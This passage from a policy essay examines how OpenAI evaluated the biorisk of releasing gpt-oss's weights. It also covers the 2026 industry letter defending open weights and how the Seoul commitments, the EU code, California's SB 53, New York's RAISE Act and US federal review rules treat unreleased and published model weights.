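OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. It first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Partway through, two other Chinese developers published Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded that these models were already so capable that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in dangerous biology.

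This was the rising baseline that had concerned NTIA in 2024. Within a few weeks, other companies' releases had made gpt-oss look less risky, though its capabilities had not changed. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm but not its rivals' models, which probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

Even so, Wallace and colleagues found that their altered model was generally the most capable open model in biology, and they thought the release might contribute "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". OpenAI accepted that risk and published the weights.

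### The outside reviewers

Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

METR (2025) described its role as deliberately narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and it was not asked about more ambitious cases, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request, but wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

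METR's most serious concern was the threshold for rating a model High, and it asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check how capable gpt-oss was, but not how close it came to the level at which OpenAI might have held it back. Meta's April 2026 framework does give some of its numbers.

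### Which commitments OpenAI cited

OpenAI measured the test results against its own framework and wrote that they "informed our decision to release". *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), a policy essay OpenAI published the same day, argues that countries using American models would be building on democratic values. It cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which favours open-weight models, and OpenAI's own advice to the White House from that March. Neither the essay nor the launch post mentions the 2023 commitments.

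OpenAI nevertheless roughly followed the 2023 promises on red-teaming and reporting. It brought in outside experts, tested whether gpt-oss could help with biological weapons and hacking, and published the results. Whether the pledge required this again depends on the scope rule, since gpt-oss was stronger than the GPT-4 of July 2023 but weaker than o3. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, five months after signing, so the pledge may have influenced it indirectly. But Altman said he delayed the release because he could not undo it, which would have been true without the pledge.

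OpenAI has since built models whose weights it could hardly publish. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, a level above High, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI sells access to Astra behind stronger safeguards, some of which would stop working if anyone could download the weights. The pledge's clause on protecting weights therefore matters far more for Astra than for gpt-oss.

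### The July 2026 open letter

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a three-page letter defending open weights. A week earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the best American ones. According to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had accused Chinese developers three days before the letter of stealing from American closed models, and had raised the possibility of sanctions. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that the administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open models.

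The companies asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and leave distillation (training one model on another's answers) legal. They wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal measures.

They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail" without outsiders noticing. Several of the companies making this argument had promised in 2023 to protect closed weights from breaches.

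Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) was first issued with 25 signatories, five of which had signed the White House commitments: IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. OpenAI and Google joined within a day. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 organisations, including Amazon, Cohere and Scale AI, which brought the number of White House signatories among them to ten.

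Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Salesforce and Stability AI are missing from the August list along with Anthropic, so Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* overstated the case when it reported that only Anthropic chose not to sign. Stability AI's absence is the odd one, because it had published weights for longer than most of the companies that signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic "the most prominent holdout".

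### Objections to the letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a company post. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or hackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

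Amodei disagreed about safety. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and biology was his main example. Like the critic whom Time quoted in 2024, he argued that an attack could come much faster than a vaccine. He wanted mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss was similar, but it was voluntary, and OpenAI did not publish the threshold for passing.

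David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, answered that a testing agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait for approval while China accepted no such delay (Fortune, 2026). The delay is a real drawback, though a much smaller one if the rule exempts weaker models, as Amodei proposed. The argument about China is harder to answer, because Amodei himself wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective.

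Huxiu's commentary criticizes the letter's comparison with open-source software. Programmers can find flaws by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so the letter's safety argument depends on people being able to test open models. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the letter, because outsiders can test a closed model but need the weights to run a fine-tuning study like the one Wallace and colleagues ran.

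Others doubted the signatories' motives. Forlini wrote that everyone commenting on the ban had a business interest in preventing it. Nvidia wants customers for its chips, and firms such as Replit, which build products on other companies' models, want those models to be cheap. She suggested that OpenAI might fear government control over which models it can sell. In June the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market over security concerns. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought this made the signatories' worry about restrictions reasonable. The episode also supports their point about control, because customers who had downloaded a model would have kept it.

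Fast Company Middle East's columnist said the enthusiasm meant little because most big developers hide the weights of their best models, and predicted that Meta was unlikely to release the weights of its Muse Spark models soon. Meta published the weights of one in October. The broader criticism still holds, because by then Meta was keeping a stronger model closed, and Google and OpenAI had signed the letter while keeping stronger models closed too.

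The dispute over distillation exposes a gap in the 2023 clause, which protects only model weights. A company can lose much of a model's value through distillation without anyone accessing its weights. Amodei estimated that large-scale distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. Huxiu's commentary criticizes the letter for not clearly distinguishing lawful distillation from theft.

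## How later rules treated published weights

Since July 2023, governments have written several more sets of rules for advanced AI models, some voluntary and some binding. Most repeat the idea behind the weight security clause, that a company must guard weights it has not released. They differ much more on whether a company must meet any condition before it publishes its weights.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most capable models to report who held their weights and how they protected them. It also commissioned the NTIA report on open models. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

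### Seoul, May 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to invest in defences against hackers and insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", repeating the heading of the 2023 clause almost word for word. The Seoul text leaves out the four duties under that heading, so it is vaguer about security than the original. It also omits the White House fact sheet's sentence about considering security risks before a release.

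The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go further than the 2023 commitments, which did not require a company to hold back a model because of a test result. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk. If safeguards could not keep a model below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *16 AI Companies Sign Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The promise makes no exception for open weights, so it applies to publishing a model as well as to selling access to one.

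The weakness of the Seoul commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds. The companies promised to consult governments and others before the next summit, in France in February 2025, but no government had to approve the thresholds. Meta published its thresholds that month in its Frontier AI Framework and set the critical one very high, at a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That is a little broader than the July 2023 wording, but it would still leave out a company that stays slightly behind the leaders.

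Mistral, xAI and Zhipu never signed the White House commitments but did sign the ones made in Seoul. All three have since published weights, as Meta has. They evidently saw no conflict between protecting unreleased weights and publishing others.

### The EU code and weights that anyone can download

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), published in July to help companies comply, includes a safety and security chapter that applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

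The Act is binding, but signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the Act in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to demand information, access models and order recalls.

Signatories must keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. Each sets a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it means to stop, a step the White House clause did not require. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection of unreleased parameters (weights) and defences against insiders among the measures that may follow from that goal.

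Under the code, this duty covers a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Giving the weights to a few hundred approved researchers, as Meta did with the original LLaMA, would therefore not end the duty, and neither would launching the model as a paid service. The White House text left both cases unclear.

The wording doesn't specify who must have made the weights public, so a company whose model leaked onto a public site could argue that its duty was over. The duty would be of little use by then.

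The code also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that people can already download. This sensibly avoids spending money to protect a model when a thief could download a better one. The White House pledge compared models with the industry frontier, whereas the code compares them with the best open-weight model, which changes the result for Meta. When Llama 3.1 405B was nearly finished, it was slightly behind the best closed models, so the White House clause narrowly excluded it if the frontier is taken to move as new models appear. But it was ahead of any model people could download, so the code's security duty would have covered it until publication, had the code existed.

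Under the exemption, each strong model that someone publishes reduces what other companies have to protect. It would have helped Meta more by 2026, because the best Chinese open-weight models had raised the threshold for protection. Muse Spark Open beat those models on some tests and lost to them on others, so Meta could have argued either way about whether it had to guard the weights before October. Meta would have had more trouble claiming the exemption for Muse Spark 1.3, which its own AI chief described as ahead of any Chinese model.

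The exemption covers only the security duty. Signatories must still judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they go ahead with it, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. Their safeguards must be robust enough for the way they distribute the model, for example by withstanding fine-tuning attacks, which is a serious demand on an open-weight developer. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before they put it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

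Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk here too, but a regulator reads them and can act on them. The regulator's strongest power, ordering a recall, works better on closed models, because a company can switch off a service but cannot recall weights it has published.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He did not single out the rules on weights. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the full code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it must show the Commission that it does so by other means.

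### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first American law to deal with the unreleased weights of frontier models. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Meta's revenue is well above that threshold. Training Llama 3.1 405B took less than 40 per cent of the computing threshold, and Meta has not disclosed the figure for its Muse models.

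These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders (summarised in Mayer Brown, 2025). This keeps the scope of the 2023 clause, since "unreleased" excludes published weights and "unauthorized" leaves companies free to authorise a release. The word "modification" adds tampering, which the White House clause hardly addressed.

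The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model. The law defines deployment broadly enough to include letting other people copy and modify a model, so publishing weights counts. The company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, though it does not set a level of risk at which the company must stop. If a company breaks its framework, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Meta's rules bar it from deploying high-risk models without adequate safeguards, so it could face a penalty if it broke that rule by publishing the weights of a model large enough to fall under SB 53.

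A company can still rewrite the test without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. For Meta, the maximum fine is also trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model, so publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, preferred a New York bill that prohibited companies from releasing models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025).

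New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Of the American measures discussed here, it came closest to setting a legal test for publishing weights. Open-weight developers would have found the test hardest to meet because they cannot cite filters and monitoring as evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the version she signed in March 2026 dropped the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that the law's wording on unreleased weights now matches SB 53's, and that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

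A Meta spokesperson called SB 53 a positive step when Newsom signed it. Meta seems to have written its April 2026 framework with the Californian law in mind, since the framework uses the same 10^26 threshold and commits the company to publishing a reason for every revision.

*California SB 53* (2025) also contains a legislative finding that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Senator Warner made nearly the same point about the White House commitments two years earlier.

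### Meta and the government's testers

The federal government has so far relied on agreements instead of legislation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests companies' models for national security risks, often before release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government.

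On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners.

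The order does not distinguish between open and closed models or require companies to protect their weights. It does make the government's access subject to conditions on cybersecurity and "insider-risk", which would refer to the government's own insiders. It also specifies that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models", so an agency could not use this part of the order to stop Meta from publishing a model.

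Three weeks later, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to have its models reviewed, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). Officials had been pressing the company by email. Kuo's *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (2026) described tense negotiations between Meta's policy staff and the Commerce Department. A Meta spokesperson said the company shared the government's aims and expected to sign soon.

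Meta did not explain the delay. The Next Web suggested that a company spending so much on AI would be reluctant to show outsiders its newest designs, and pointed out that Muse Spark, released that April, was closed. This is plausible. As long as Meta published its best models, the government could download them after release like everyone else. Once Meta had a closed model, it could negotiate over access to it.

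On 4 August, Meta attended a White House meeting where officials presented the voluntary review framework that the June order had called for. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework. It is unclear whether Meta also signed a separate testing agreement with CAISI. Meta was no longer refusing to take part by the autumn, when Zuckerberg signed the 29 September accord on internal controls and outside audits.

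### A review that leaves out open weights

The August framework is secret, and outsiders know about it mainly from unnamed people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. It excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released.

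For the models it covers, the framework includes something close to the weight security clause. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a much stricter limit than the one in the 2023 clause.

Meta may never have to submit anything for government review under the White House framework. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but might not affect Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. Meta's open models are exempt by definition, and its closed ones may not be good enough at hacking to require review. Meta would then be in much the same position as in July 2023, when it joined a pledge that did not cover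 the model it had just released.

The definition also depends on whether the company will publish the weights, which it may not have decided yet. A model in testing is neither open nor closed, because its weights are private whatever the developer plans to do with them. Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for about ten weeks before publishing a version of it. Under the reported definition, the model could have counted as closed in August and open in October, and a company could avoid review by announcing that it would publish the weights.

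### Reasons for the exemption, and objections

Ramkumar describes the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that after the alarm over Chinese models, the administration may want more American open models to compete with them. A review that delayed each new release by up to a month would hinder that effort. The companies behind the July letter had also asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework was presented. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports those meetings but does not claim they led to the exemption.

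There is also a practical reason, although none of these reports gives it. The order's system gives trusted partners early access so they can repair their defences before everyone else has the model. A developer that publishes weights usually releases them to everyone at once, so there is no early-access stage unless the developer adds one.

Yet the case for checking a model before release is stronger when its weights will be public. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, and the company responded by switching them off worldwide. Nobody could have done that if the weights had been published. The exemption makes most sense if open models stay well behind the closed models the government has already examined, but by mid-2026 the best open models were no longer far behind.

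Nolan also objects that the framework leaves out the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is true, but including open models would not have changed much, since a Chinese company is unlikely to voluntarily give the American government its unreleased weights.

Some open-weight developers are unhappy with the exemption as well. It spares them a delay and may help those trying to catch up. But Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. They had little chance to ask, since smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left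 and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

Officials said they were keeping the document secret for national security reasons and because it was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, responded that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, particularly for the definition of a covered model, because a company needs it to tell whether the framework applies to it. The White House had still not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

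The exemption may not last, because Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. If they did, Meta might have to decide whether to offer the government a model before publishing it, which none of the earlier American rules required.

The table sets these instruments beside the 2023 commitments. The entries for the August framework rest on press reports.

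| Instrument | Force | Protection of unreleased weights | Test for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Voluntary | Yes, for models beyond the frontier | None; outside testing and a public report for models in scope |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Voluntary | Yes, in general terms | The company's own risk thresholds |
| EU code, security chapter (July 2025) | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law; Meta did not sign | Yes, until anyone can download the weights; models weaker than a downloadable one are exempt | Risks must be acceptable by the company's own criteria; report to the AI Office |
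| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Binding, with civil penalties | Yes, including against tampering | The company's own published framework; transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (in force January 2027) | Binding | Yes, in the same words as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53; the original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models is gone |
| Executive order (June 2026) | Voluntary for companies | Only while the government has access to a model | None; authorises no mandatory licence |
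| Review framework (August 2026) | Voluntary and unpublished | Secure storage and access logs during review, for closed models | Government review of up to 30 days for some closed models; none for open ones |
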